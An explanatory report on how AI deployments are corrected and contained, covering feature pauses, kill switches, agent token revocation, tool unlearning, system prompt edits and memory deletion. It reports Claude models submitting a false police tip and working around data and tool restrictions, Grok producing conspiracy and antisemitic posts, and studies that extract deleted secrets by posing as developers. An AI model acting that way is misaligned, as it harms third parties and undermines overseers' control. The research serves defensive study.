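Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people on February 22, 2024, about three weeks after launching the feature. Gemini had produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The pause also blocked all harmless pictures of people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks. Google began restoring it on August 28, using a new image model and starting with paying users, so the lasting fix took about six months.

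xAI restricted Grok's image tools in two steps in January 2026, half a year after pausing the Grok bot over its posts. People on the social network X had been using Grok to undress real people in photographs. On January 9, the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could do this but let the rest continue. The separate Grok app remained open to non-subscribers. On January 14, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. Both steps restricted what users could do with the tool, and xAI gave no date for a change to the image model itself.

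Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had to stop freeway driving twice in 2026 because of the same behavior. In May, some of its cars drove into freeway construction zones that were closed to traffic, and the company paused its freeway routes. A June notice from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, describes this restriction as an interim measure while Waymo developed a remedy. Waymo started updating the cars' software on June 16 and began returning cars to freeways on June 25, according to the recall report on file with NHTSA. Cars had not yet returned to San Francisco Bay Area freeways on July 30, when *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that they would be back within days.

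The update didn't end the behavior. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving on November 11, after three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. The department noted that such incidents had continued despite the earlier restriction and repairs (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in the five of its 13 areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Passengers there could still use the service on slower city streets.

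Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the filing listed 11 entries into closed freeway lanes and included no final fix. For now, only the restriction prevents the behavior. The behavior is rare, which may help explain why the June update looked sufficient. Waymo said in May that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. That figure includes city streets, but a handful of failures could still easily take months to show up.

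### When the switch itself fails

On December 11, 2024, OpenAI's engineers identified the cause of a failure within minutes but needed more than four hours to fix it. OpenAI runs its models on clusters of servers that it manages with a system called Kubernetes. Kubernetes has a data plane, which runs the models, and a control plane, which engineers use to make changes. That afternoon, the engineers installed a new monitoring service that made every server send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and in the largest clusters the control plane failed.

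OpenAI's models could have kept running for a while without the control plane, but the company's programs found one another through a directory that depended on it. Saved copies of the directory hid the problem for up to 20 minutes while the installation of a new service continued. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) lists the first alarm at 3:13 p.m. and the identification of the cause at 3:16, just as customers began to notice. The fix was to remove the new service, but that required the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond.

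The engineers tried to regain access to the control plane by simultaneously shrinking the clusters to reduce the load, blocking new requests to the control plane, and giving it more computing power. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. OpenAI had no emergency route to the control plane at the time and afterwards promised to build one.

A switch can also work as designed and still cause another problem. Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 began when engineers used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool. They had used the switch many times, but never on that type of rule, and it exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. In drills at Meta in 2021, engineers used the emergency push to turn off many app features at once. The apps had an old safeguard that treated a large number of pushed settings as a sign of damaged storage, so many devices discarded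 all their settings and returned to the defaults. Such a reset would restore any unwanted behavior that is on by default and turned off only by a setting.

Cloudflare's engineers normally reach their repair tools through Cloudflare's own network, so the company has since built backup access to 18 key services. More than 200 staff practiced using it on April 7, 2026.

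## What does revoking an agent's tool access stop, and what does it leave?

When an agent misuses its access to one person's email or one company's files, someone can revoke that access alone, whereas a feature switch affects everyone who uses the feature. The agent's later attempts should then fail, whatever its weights or system prompt lead it to try. How soon they fail depends on how the outside service checks permission. Revoking access does not undo anything the agent has already done.

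### How an agent gets access

Suppose a user wants an agent to answer email. The user adds a connector (sometimes called a tool server), a program that turns the agent's tool calls into requests to the mail service. The mail service needs evidence that the user agreed to this access. Many services handle this with OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

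The user signs in to the mail service, which lists the permissions, called scopes, that the connector requests, such as reading or sending mail. If the user agrees, the service's authorization server issues two credentials called tokens, which are unrelated to the text tokens a model processes. The access token accompanies every request and expires after a set time. The refresh token usually lasts longer, and the connector uses it only to get a new access token when the old one expires.

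When the model produces a call to send a message, the harness checks its own rules and passes the call to the connector. The connector attaches the access token and sends the request, and the mail service checks the token and its scope before sending the mail. The model never needs to see the tokens for the mail service.

Someone can break this chain in several places.

| Where someone cuts access | What stops | What can continue |
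|---|---|---|
| Harness: remove the tool from its list | This agent's calls to the tool | Calls from other agents that share the connector |
| Connector: delete its stored tokens | Requests from this connector | Requests from anyone who holds a copy of the tokens |
| Authorization server: revoke the refresh token | New access tokens | Requests with the current access token, at services that check only its signature and expiry |
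| Outside service: block the connector | All its new requests to that service | Jobs that the service accepted earlier |

Cutting access in the harness is usually quickest because it needs nobody else's cooperation. It is also the narrowest measure, and it doesn't disable a leaked token. A "disconnect" button can be ambiguous because it might delete the connector's copy of the tokens without notifying the authorization server, in which case other copies could still work.

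### From revocation to the last accepted request

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard procedure. The client, here the connector, sends the token to a special address at the authorization server. The server checks the client's identity, confirms that it issued the token to that client, and invalidates the token. This should happen immediately, but the change may reach some of the provider's servers before others.

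The effect depends on which token the client revokes. The standard requires every authorization server to be able to revoke refresh tokens, but only recommends that it be able to revoke access tokens. A server that can do both should, when a refresh token is revoked, also revoke the access tokens that came from the same consent. If the client revokes only an access token, the server may choose whether to revoke the refresh token too. If the refresh token remains valid, the connector can use it to get a new access token.

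An access token can keep working even after the refresh token is gone. Some access tokens are reference numbers, so the mail service has to look up what they permit on the authorization server at every request. Revocation then takes effect at the next request. Other access tokens contain the user, the scopes, the expiry time and a digital signature, all of which the mail service can verify by itself. This saves a query on every request, but it also means that the mail service receives no notice of a revocation.

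The signature on an access token proves that a trusted issuer created the token and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't prove that the issuer still wants services to accept it, as API Evangelist (2026), a website about APIs, points out. A service that checks only the token's signature and contents will accept it until it expires, even if an administrator has since disabled the account.

An authorization server can end a self-contained token early by notifying the services that accept it, but Lodderstedt and colleagues noted that no standard covered this exchange when they wrote. The server can instead issue short-lived tokens and let them expire. The revocation standard doesn't specify a lifetime, so the delay before access ends depends on what each service chooses.

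Suppose access tokens are self-contained and last 60 minutes, and a revocation takes 1 minute to reach all of the authorization server's machines. The user revokes the refresh token at 12:00. Just before 12:01, the connector reaches a machine that has not yet received the change and gets a new access token, valid until 13:01. Just before 13:01, the agent asks the mail service to export the whole mailbox. The service checks the token only at the start, and the export takes 15 minutes.

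longest delay = spread of the revocation + token lifetime + last job = 1 + 60 + 15 = 76 minutes

An agent that makes ten requests a minute could make about 610 of them before the service refused it. The delay is typically shorter. If the connector renews its token only on expiry, the token has an average of 30 minutes left when the user revokes access at a random moment. Five-minute tokens would cut the longest delay to 21 minutes, but the connector would have to renew them 12 times as often. With reference-number tokens, the token's lifetime no longer adds to the delay, so the longest delay is 16 minutes. If the user had revoked only the access token on a server that leaves the refresh token valid, the agent could have kept its access until the refresh token expired, or indefinitely if it had no expiry.

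A successful response from the authorization server is weak evidence that access has ended. The standard requires servers to return the same success code, 200, whether they have just revoked the token or it was already invalid. According to its documentation, one such server, AuthHero, also returns 200 and does nothing when the token belongs to a different client, although the standard requires an error in that case. An operator who sent the wrong connector's credentials would see a success code while the agent's token kept working. A better check is to try the old token on a harmless request at each service that accepts it.

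The standard is also written for revocation requests from the client itself, which is awkward in an incident, when a security team may be dealing with an agent with a dozen connectors. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that an incident management tool could send to an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new sign-in. The proposal is a draft, not a standard. It would also disconnect the user's other programs at that service, and self-contained tokens would presumably still have to be handled separately.

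### Permission and capability

Revoking an agent's tool access removes its permission to use the tool but leaves the model's ability to use it intact, a distinction Xu and colleagues draw in their survey of unlearning. If an agent has been sending careless emails, revoking its mail access only suppresses the behavior, which could resume as soon as someone restores that access.

Researchers have also tried to remove the ability itself. In *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng and Amiri (2025) start from models trained on examples of tool use, which puts the skill into the weights. A developer might want to delete the skill of using a tool that has a security flaw or has gone out of service. Cheng and Amiri's method, ToolDelete, trains the model to respond to requests for the deleted tools as a version without tool training would, while keeping its skill with the other tools. To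 protect general abilities, it also adjusts the weights by task arithmetic, which adds or subtracts the differences in weights between versions of a model.

One experiment deleted 20% of the tools from ToolAlpaca 7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. The model's score on the deleted tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7. The deletion did no visible damage to its score on the retained tools, which rose from 73.1 to 73.3 in the figures that Xu and colleagues cite, and to 75.1 in the paper's main results. A measure of general ability fell from 24.1 to 23.1.

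ToolDelete's score of 28.7 is well below the 58.3 left by a method that works only through the prompt, so changing the weights achieved much more. It is also below the 38.5 left by retraining the model without the deleted tools, which is the strict standard for unlearning. The retrained model kept about half the original score, presumably because skill with some tools carries over to others. ToolDelete's score is still well above zero, though, whereas an agent whose token no longer works can't complete any request with it.

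ToolDelete took 74.8% less training time than retraining, but it still requires a training run, and the provider then has to test and deploy the updated model. Customers who use the model through an API can't do this themselves. Cheng and Amiri tested ToolDelete only on models that are small compared with commercial agents. Many current agents also receive descriptions of their tools in the prompt and can use tools they weren't trained on, so deleting the skill for one tool may work less well in them.

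Revoking tool permissions is the better first step for most incidents. Removing the capability from the model makes more sense when the developer will not control the permissions later, for example because it plans to publish the weights.

Changing a model's weights but leaving its tools connected can leave unlearned information within reach. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) reports that models trained to unlearn certain facts and then deployed as agents could recover answers through their tools that they could no longer recall on their own. The paper proposes a second stage of training, in simulated settings with tools, to discourage the model from looking for what it has unlearned. Revoking the search tool would also close this route, but it would block every legitimate search too.

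### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites and servers. In some cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted. In others, it got around restrictions on data or on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and considered the cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

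Anthropic assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam; nobody had forwarded it to them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's notice to October 7, 81 days after the model submitted the form.

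Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and said it was modifying Claude's training to make such behavior less likely. Cutting off access reliably prevents Claude from submitting another false tip during an evaluation, but it doesn't cover internal use, where some of the actions happened. It could also make safety tests less informative, because a model that can't reach real websites may behave differently from one that can. The restriction leaves the tendency itself in place, and removing that would require changing the model's weights.

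Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Losing a tool mid-task creates that situation. An agent that loses its email connector can still send the message if it has a browser signed in to the same mailbox. Xu and colleagues include alternate tools among the conditions that a test of removal should cover. An operator can reduce the risk by stopping the agent's current run before revoking anything, then cutting every route to the same account at once.

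### What revocation cannot undo

Cutting off web access in October could not retract a form submitted in July. The website's spam filter had limited the harm, but Anthropic controlled neither the filter nor the record. When a developer removes a capability, that does not undo earlier actions either. Xu and colleagues note that the ToolDelete experiments did not test whether earlier tool calls had left information in files, messages or outside services.

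Some effects keep growing after access ends, so they need attention first. A service that checks the token only when a request arrives will finish a long export or mass mailing it has already accepted. The agent may also have set up weekly reports, mail-forwarding rules or other tasks that run indefinitely inside the service and may need no further token from the agent. Someone has to find and cancel these one by one.

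The operator can sometimes compensate for a finished action by taking a new one that offsets it, such as refunding a payment. For effects that can't be offset, the operator can only disclose them to the people concerned.

| What the agent did | Possible remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Started a job that is still running | Cancel it, if the service allows this | The steps it has completed |
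| Changed or deleted a file | Restore a backup or an earlier version | Copies, and work that others based on the faulty version |
| Created a record, such as a booking or a police tip | Delete or correct it, often through its owner | Decisions that people made while it stood |
| Made a payment | Refund it | Fees, and the time the money was missing |
| Sent a misleading message | Send a correction | The original, and anything the recipient did because of it |
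| Sent private information to an outsider | Disclose the leak and ask the recipient to delete the information | The recipient's knowledge, and copies that nobody can trace |

The last row is the hardest because, as Xu and colleagues put it, compensation can address records "without undoing disclosure". Even a recipient's promise to delete the information doesn't prove that every copy is gone. Xu and colleagues recommend that a report on a removal list separately what the operator has verified, what it has suppressed, what it has asked others to do, and what nobody can verify. In the Philadelphia case, the police could confirm from their own records what had happened to the tip, which Anthropic could not have done alone.

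All of these remedies depend on a log of the agent's tool calls, with the time, target and result of each. Without one, the operator may not know which of a thousand files the agent changed. The operator should save the log before deleting a connector that might hold the only copy, and make sure someone still has enough access to clean up. Information the agent read through its tools may also remain in an open conversation or in the agent's memory, and someone has to delete it separately.

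The longer the delay, the fewer effects anyone can reverse. An operator can cancel a scheduled email only until it goes out, and can restore a file only while a backup exists. If the false tip had reached a detective in July, a notice in October could have corrected the case file but could not have recovered the hours spent on the tip.

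## How fast can a system prompt be changed, and how well does the change hold?

Behavior that consists only of text, such as flattery or false claims, can continue after an agent's tools are cut off. Short of turning the feature off, the quickest remedy is usually to edit the system prompt. The model reads the prompt again with every request, so changing it requires no training, and the new version can take effect as soon as it reaches the servers. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt to reduce its flattery before restoring an earlier model. Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, note that steering a product by prompt is cheaper than fine-tuning and faster to revise.

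### What delays an edit

Writing a new line in a system prompt takes minutes. Review and testing take longer and can still miss problems. Several weeks of testing missed a problem with the line about verbosity in Claude Code's system prompt.

The new prompt then has to replace the old one everywhere, and conversations already open may keep the old instruction, as in Codex. Even if the server swaps in the new prompt, the conversation history still contains the model's earlier answers. After twenty flattering replies, the next one may be flattering too, because the model predicts each reply from the whole conversation.

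When a prompt ships inside a program, as Codex's does, a fix doesn't reach users until they update. The provider also can't edit prompts that other developers have written for their own products. Software often assembles a prompt from several pieces, so the faulty line may not be in the file engineers are looking at. xAI had this problem with its chatbot Grok in July 2025, two months after a simpler failure.

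### Grok in May and July 2025

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the bot that replies publicly when X users tag it in a post. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, when people asked about baseball or a picture of a dog. When users objected, Grok apologized and then brought it up again, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behavior stopped within a few hours. CNBC had reproduced the behavior from several accounts and found that Grok was giving a different answer by the morning of May 15.

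Late that day, xAI blamed an unauthorized change that had bypassed its review of prompt edits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company restored the previous prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not name the person responsible. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* expressed doubt, without proof, that it was an ordinary employee.

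The July failure lasted longer. At about 11 PM on July 7, a change to software upstream of the bot added old, discarded instructions to its prompt. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed that morning and disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM, 16 hours after the change. These times come from the company's statement, which the Dutch web page *groks instructies* reproduces. xAI had promised a monitoring team in May, but the faulty prompt still ran through the night, and at least three more hours passed between the discovery and the shutdown.

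xAI used ablation to trace the behavior to three of the added lines. One described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post and to reply "just like a human". According to xAI, the three lines led Grok to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hateful ones. The company deleted the added instructions, reorganized the code and reran the posts that had triggered the worst replies.

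xAI turned the bot back on when it published this explanation, early on July 12, as Hadas Gold of CNN reported (Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*). People could still talk to Grok privately in the meantime.

| Stage (Pacific time) | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty prompt goes live | May 14, about 3:15 AM | July 7, about 11 PM |
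| Behavior stops | Within a few hours | July 8, about 3:13 PM, when xAI disables the bot |
| Normal service returns | By May 15 | Early July 12, about three and a half days after the shutdown |
| xAI explains | Late May 15 | Early July 12 |

Critics doubted parts of the July explanation. Willison (2025) pointed out that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Some of the other old instructions do appear there. For example, a passage about not deferring to "mainstream authority or media" matches the prompt that xAI published on May 16, which Saeedy (2025) quotes in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. The added text was therefore plausibly a leftover, but the published prompts were not a complete record of the bot's actual instructions.

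Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a faulty prompt, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. He said so before xAI gave its explanation, and he was judging a different line of the prompt from the one xAI later blamed. His line came from a new prompt that xAI published on July 6, which said that answers "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI says the fault affected no other service that used the model. This is weak evidence against a change in training, because a private chat contains no thread of other people's posts for the model to imitate.

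Outsiders can't settle the question, because xAI changed several things before the bot returned. It deleted the old instructions, and on the night of July 8 it removed the July 6 line. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, an update it had planned before the incident. The revised prompt again allowed politically incorrect claims but now required "empirical evidence", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI evidently didn't think this line was the cause.

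### Deleting a line and adding one

The behavior in May appears to have come from a direct instruction in the system prompt. xAI did not disclose the wording but said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Deleting an instruction like that removes the cause, at least from new conversations.

The July case is less clear. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a tendency in the weights than the effect of a line in the prompt. If he was right, the old instructions made the tendency worse, but deleting them didn't remove it, and another instruction or a persistent user could still bring it out.

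Deleting a line from a system prompt may not restore the earlier behavior. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI employee had added it, and the company then removed it, but The Decoder reports that Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer. In April, Grok still wasn't repeating its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or some other control outside the prompt.

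When a behavior comes from the weights, the system prompt has no line to delete, so the provider adds one. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins. xAI added a line in July 2025, after Grok 4 was found to search for Musk's views before answering some questions. Willison (2025) quotes the new instruction to base answers on "independent analysis", and xAI said it would also correct the model itself. An added line only suppresses the behavior. It has to work again in every response, and it has no effect when a developer uses the same model without it.

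### How reliably models follow the system prompt

Models learn during training to give system prompt instructions priority, but they learn this imperfectly (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*), and nothing in the software forces them to obey.

Yeo and Kim measured compliance in 16 models that can read images. Each test paired a question about an image with a rule in the system prompt, such as a required format or a topic to avoid. In half of the tests, the user's message explicitly contradicted the rule. Another model graded the answers for following the rule and for answering the question correctly.

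| Model | Followed the rule, no conflict | Followed the rule, user contradicts it | Answer score with default prompt | Answer score with a rule, no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5% | 83.3% | 75.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% | 75.0% | 83.1 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 30.4% | 76.6 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.9% | 8.4% | 78.1 | 46.2 |

The best commercial models held up well when users pushed back, but they broke about one rule in six even without pushback. Qwen3-VL-32B, whose weights are public, gave in to users almost every time. Smaller versions of the same model resisted somewhat more often, in 17% to 19% of cases. By contrast, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that larger models in the Gemma 4 family gave more weight to the system prompt. A provider therefore can't assume that a bigger model will follow a line added to the system prompt more reliably.

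Results also depend on the test. In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 followed the system prompt in 99.2% of cases where the user challenged a rule directly and in 97.0% where the user asked for something that would break it without mentioning it. The averages for all 32 models were 85.8% and 83.1%. The indirect requests are more like the ones that lead to most unwanted behavior. Someone who shares a bad business plan doesn't ask the model to ignore its rule against flattery, so the model has to recognize that the rule applies.

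A model can recognize that the system prompt takes priority and still fail to follow it. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) gave models one task in the system prompt and a conflicting one from the user. Before any extra training, six open models produced exactly the response that the system prompt called for in 9.7% to 55.0% of cases, a strict standard that counts partly correct responses as failures. In the same paper, about 81% of Qwen3.5-9B's responses that matched neither task came from what *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) calls response realization failure, in which the model's reasoning identifies the instructions and ranks them correctly but its final answer breaks them. Clearer wording would probably not help much with failures of this kind.

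A provider that responds to each incident by adding a line to the system prompt also makes the older lines less reliable. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 simple rules to the prompt of an adventure game, each telling the model to output certain text under certain conditions. All five models they tested followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules rose, even though the conversations were short and no user argued. The real prompts they collected averaged 5.1 rules. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may be able to follow more rules before their pass rates fall.

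Long conversations weaken instructions further. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks in which compliance fell as the text in front of the model grew longer. Even a constant rate leaves many long conversations with a lapse. Suppose a model follows an added line in 95% of its replies and each reply is independent of the others. In a conversation with 20 replies, the chance of at least one lapse is

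1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If a model follows the changed system prompt in 99% of its replies, the chance of at least one lapse in 20 replies is about 18%, assuming the replies are independent. In practice they are not, because a lapse stays in the conversation history and may make another more likely.

Naming the unwanted behavior could also backfire, since the instruction puts the word in front of the model in every request. There is little evidence on this. About half of the 239 handwritten tests by Mu and colleagues include a list of banned words, but they measure whether the model avoids the words, not whether the list makes it more likely to use them. A provider can test this by running the same requests with no added line, with a line that names the behavior, and with a line that only describes what the model should do instead.

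### Side effects and testing

In Yeo and Kim's tests, adding a rule lowered the scores for answering the question itself by 30% to 70%, even when the user did not object. Some of these rules were demanding, such as listing the coordinates of objects before answering, so a short correction would probably lower scores less. Small drops matter too, as they did with Claude Code's verbosity line.

A prompt change can also affect subjects that its author never considered. On May 15, 2025, Grok questioned the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed this to the same unauthorized change behind the South Africa claims. The regular prompt may have contributed, since the version that xAI published the next day described the bot as "extremely skeptical". By May 21, The Decoder found Grok relying on mainstream academic sources for both subjects.

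The same system prompt can help one model and hurt another. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tested how long models keep following instructions over many turns. Gemini 3 Pro lasted nearly five turns longer with a system prompt that outlined the task, while Llama 4 did about 2% better on one measure without it. An instruction that worked on the old model therefore needs retesting when the provider switches to a new one.

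A prompt edit needs the same tests as a new model. These should cover ordinary tasks, long conversations and users who push back, as well as the requests that caused the complaints. The tests also have to use the full text the model receives. xAI says it tests new models together with the bot's prompt before release, but the July instructions came from other software, so checking the prompt file alone would not have revealed them.

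Full testing may take days, which is too slow in an emergency. Restoring the last prompt that worked, as xAI did in May, is usually safer than writing a new line, because that prompt has already been through testing and real use. It is less safe if the model or the surrounding software has changed since, and the instructions that caused the July failure were old ones. A provider that needs a new line can release it in stages while running the longer tests.

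## What remains after an AI's memory is deleted?

Deleting a stored memory usually carries little risk for others because it affects only one person or one agent, whereas a system prompt affects everyone who uses a product. Deletion also takes only moments, whether a user presses a button or an operator removes a row from a database. But the system may already have copied the record's content to several other places, and the agent can keep using those copies.

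### Where a remembered item goes

If a user gives an agent her home address and asks it to book a dentist nearby, her message becomes part of the transcript, and the memory system may save the address as a fact about her. If the conversation grows long, the harness replaces the older messages with a summary, which may include the address. Many systems also turn stored text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and keep them in an index so the agent can search by topic.

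The server also caches its computation on the prompt, and everything it computed after the address came in may depend on the address. Finally, the agent may have a plan it has not yet carried out, such as searching for dentists within a mile of her street.

| Place | What it contains | Effect of deleting only the saved fact |
|---|---|---|
| Saved fact | The address | Gone |
| Transcript | The original message | None |
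| Summary | "Wants a dentist near Elm Street" | None, unless the system rebuilds it |
| Search index | Numbers computed from the text | May stay until the system recomputes them |
| Cached computation | Intermediate results for later text | None until the cache expires |
| Current plan | A search near the address | None |

Xu and colleagues argue that a removal should cover direct copies of an item, anything derived from them, and anything that could restore the item later, which would include a backup. A leftover log, such as the one OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days, matters for privacy but probably has little effect on behavior, because the model presumably never reads it. Leftover summaries and plans are more likely to affect behavior, because the model does read them.

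### Summaries that outlast the record

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) measures how much deleted information survives in summaries. The researchers took 50 chat histories and hid a random code, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", in one message of each. After a memory system processed each history, they deleted the code in one of several ways and tried to get it back. They asked for it directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and posed as developers who needed a debug dump. There were about 5.6 billion possible codes, so a model was very unlikely to guess the right one.

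The table shows the share of codes that came back when the system stored both the messages and summaries of key facts. Each figure is for whichever of the two leaked more.

| What the operator deletes | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The code in the original messages | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| The same, then writes new summaries | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| The code everywhere in memory | 0 | 0 |
| The code everywhere, leaving a redaction mark | 0 | 0 |

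With no deletion, GPT-4o-mini leaked 20% of the codes, so deleting the original text made no measurable difference. The leak rate was low only because most summaries had left the code out. When the system stored only the raw messages, GPT-4o-mini leaked 70% of the codes before deletion and none afterwards. Summarizing therefore makes a memory less likely to reveal a secret in ordinary use but harder to clear. Writing new summaries only halved the leak, because the system did not fully remove the old ones first.

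*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent that had received a secret and then lost the source record with an otherwise identical control that had never received it. A single direct question recovered the secret from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of 200 more that used unfamiliar kinds of data. The controls never produced it. The high rate isn't surprising, because the "summary" in this test repeated the records word for word.

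In another, more informative experiment, they split each code into three parts, stored the parts in separate records and gave the model a rule for joining them. The complete code appeared nowhere in memory, so an operator searching for it would have found nothing to delete. Three models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

A system can prevent much of this by recording which sources each summary came from. The operator can then delete a record together with every summary that used it, and rebuild those summaries from the remaining sources. Saleh and colleagues recovered nothing after doing this, but their benchmark tracked every source perfectly, which a real product might not. They also tried a filter that stopped the agent from saving the secret again, but the agent could still answer from the old summary.

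The results also show how a test can miss a leak. With one answer format, two models scored zero recoveries because the scoring program checked the wrong field, even though about three quarters of their replies contained the secret.

### Secrets that no single record states

Sometimes people can work out a secret by combining the remaining records, even if no single record contains it. For example, if a contract includes a company's name, a filing lists the company's owner, and a note about a dinner mentions the owner's spouse, anyone who reads all three can connect the spouse to the contract.

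*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) placed 456 secrets of this kind in 15 simulated histories averaging 2,893 messages each. After each deletion, the researchers gave a model a four-choice question that it could decline to answer. In one version, the model had to find the evidence through the agent's own search. In the other, it received every surviving record relevant to the secret. The first version measures what the agent still retrieves, and the second measures what its memory could still reveal, so a large gap between them suggests that the deletion suppressed the secret without removing it.

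In a memory that stores and retrieves single messages, deleting the message that stated the secret cut the rate of recovery through the agent's search from 91–95% to 57–60%. But when the model received the surviving records, it still answered correctly at least 96% of the time. Across all five memory designs tested, models given the surviving records answered correctly 85–99% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then let the model pick ten more messages to delete from 20 that the search had found. After that, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable, although deleting the right three messages on average, and five at most, would have been enough. The search often missed the right messages because they didn't resemble the request to forget. For example, a note about a dinner doesn't look much like a request to forget a business deal. They gave each secret an average of about 16 different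 combinations of messages that revealed it, and most real facts probably have fewer.

### Asking an agent to forget

Many people will tell an agent to forget something rather than look for a delete button. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such requests with BEMULA, a benchmark of 50 simulated dialogues containing 135 of them. Some requests concern a single fact, and others cover a period of time or a whole subject, such as everything medical. Each dialogue has a second version in which small talk replaces the requests. This version shows whether the system stored the information at all, so a system that never stored it gets no credit for forgetting it.

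To pass a request, a system had to stop giving out the fact, resist five kinds of trick question, keep unrelated memories, and still be able to learn similar facts. The researchers tested six memory systems, most of them with three different language models. The best combination passed 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

This standard is strict because one wrong answer fails the whole request. The systems did better on plain questions about the forgotten facts, handling between 7% and 41% correctly. None resisted more than 36% of the trick questions.

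Most requests failed because they never led to a deletion. The simplest system stored the request as one more message. LightMem updates its records offline, so it could not act on the request during the dialogue. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation once and never edits the result. An agent's statement that it has forgotten something is therefore poor evidence that anything was deleted from its memory.

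LangMem did delete records, but sometimes the wrong ones. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it correctly answered only 20% of questions about unrelated facts, and its deletions included a street address that nobody had asked it to forget. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it answered 74% correctly, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the design of the memory.

Replacing a fact looked easier. When a user asked to replace an old value with a new one, every system running on the two stronger models gave the new value at least 62% of the time. But the old value usually stayed in memory, and trick questions often got the system to reveal it. A delete button avoids some of these problems because no model has to interpret the request, but it can still leave summaries and other copies behind.

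### Forgetting in the middle of a task

A working agent has often used a piece of information before anyone asks the agent to forget it. The information may not have come from the user. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and a security program may flag the page only after the agent has read it.

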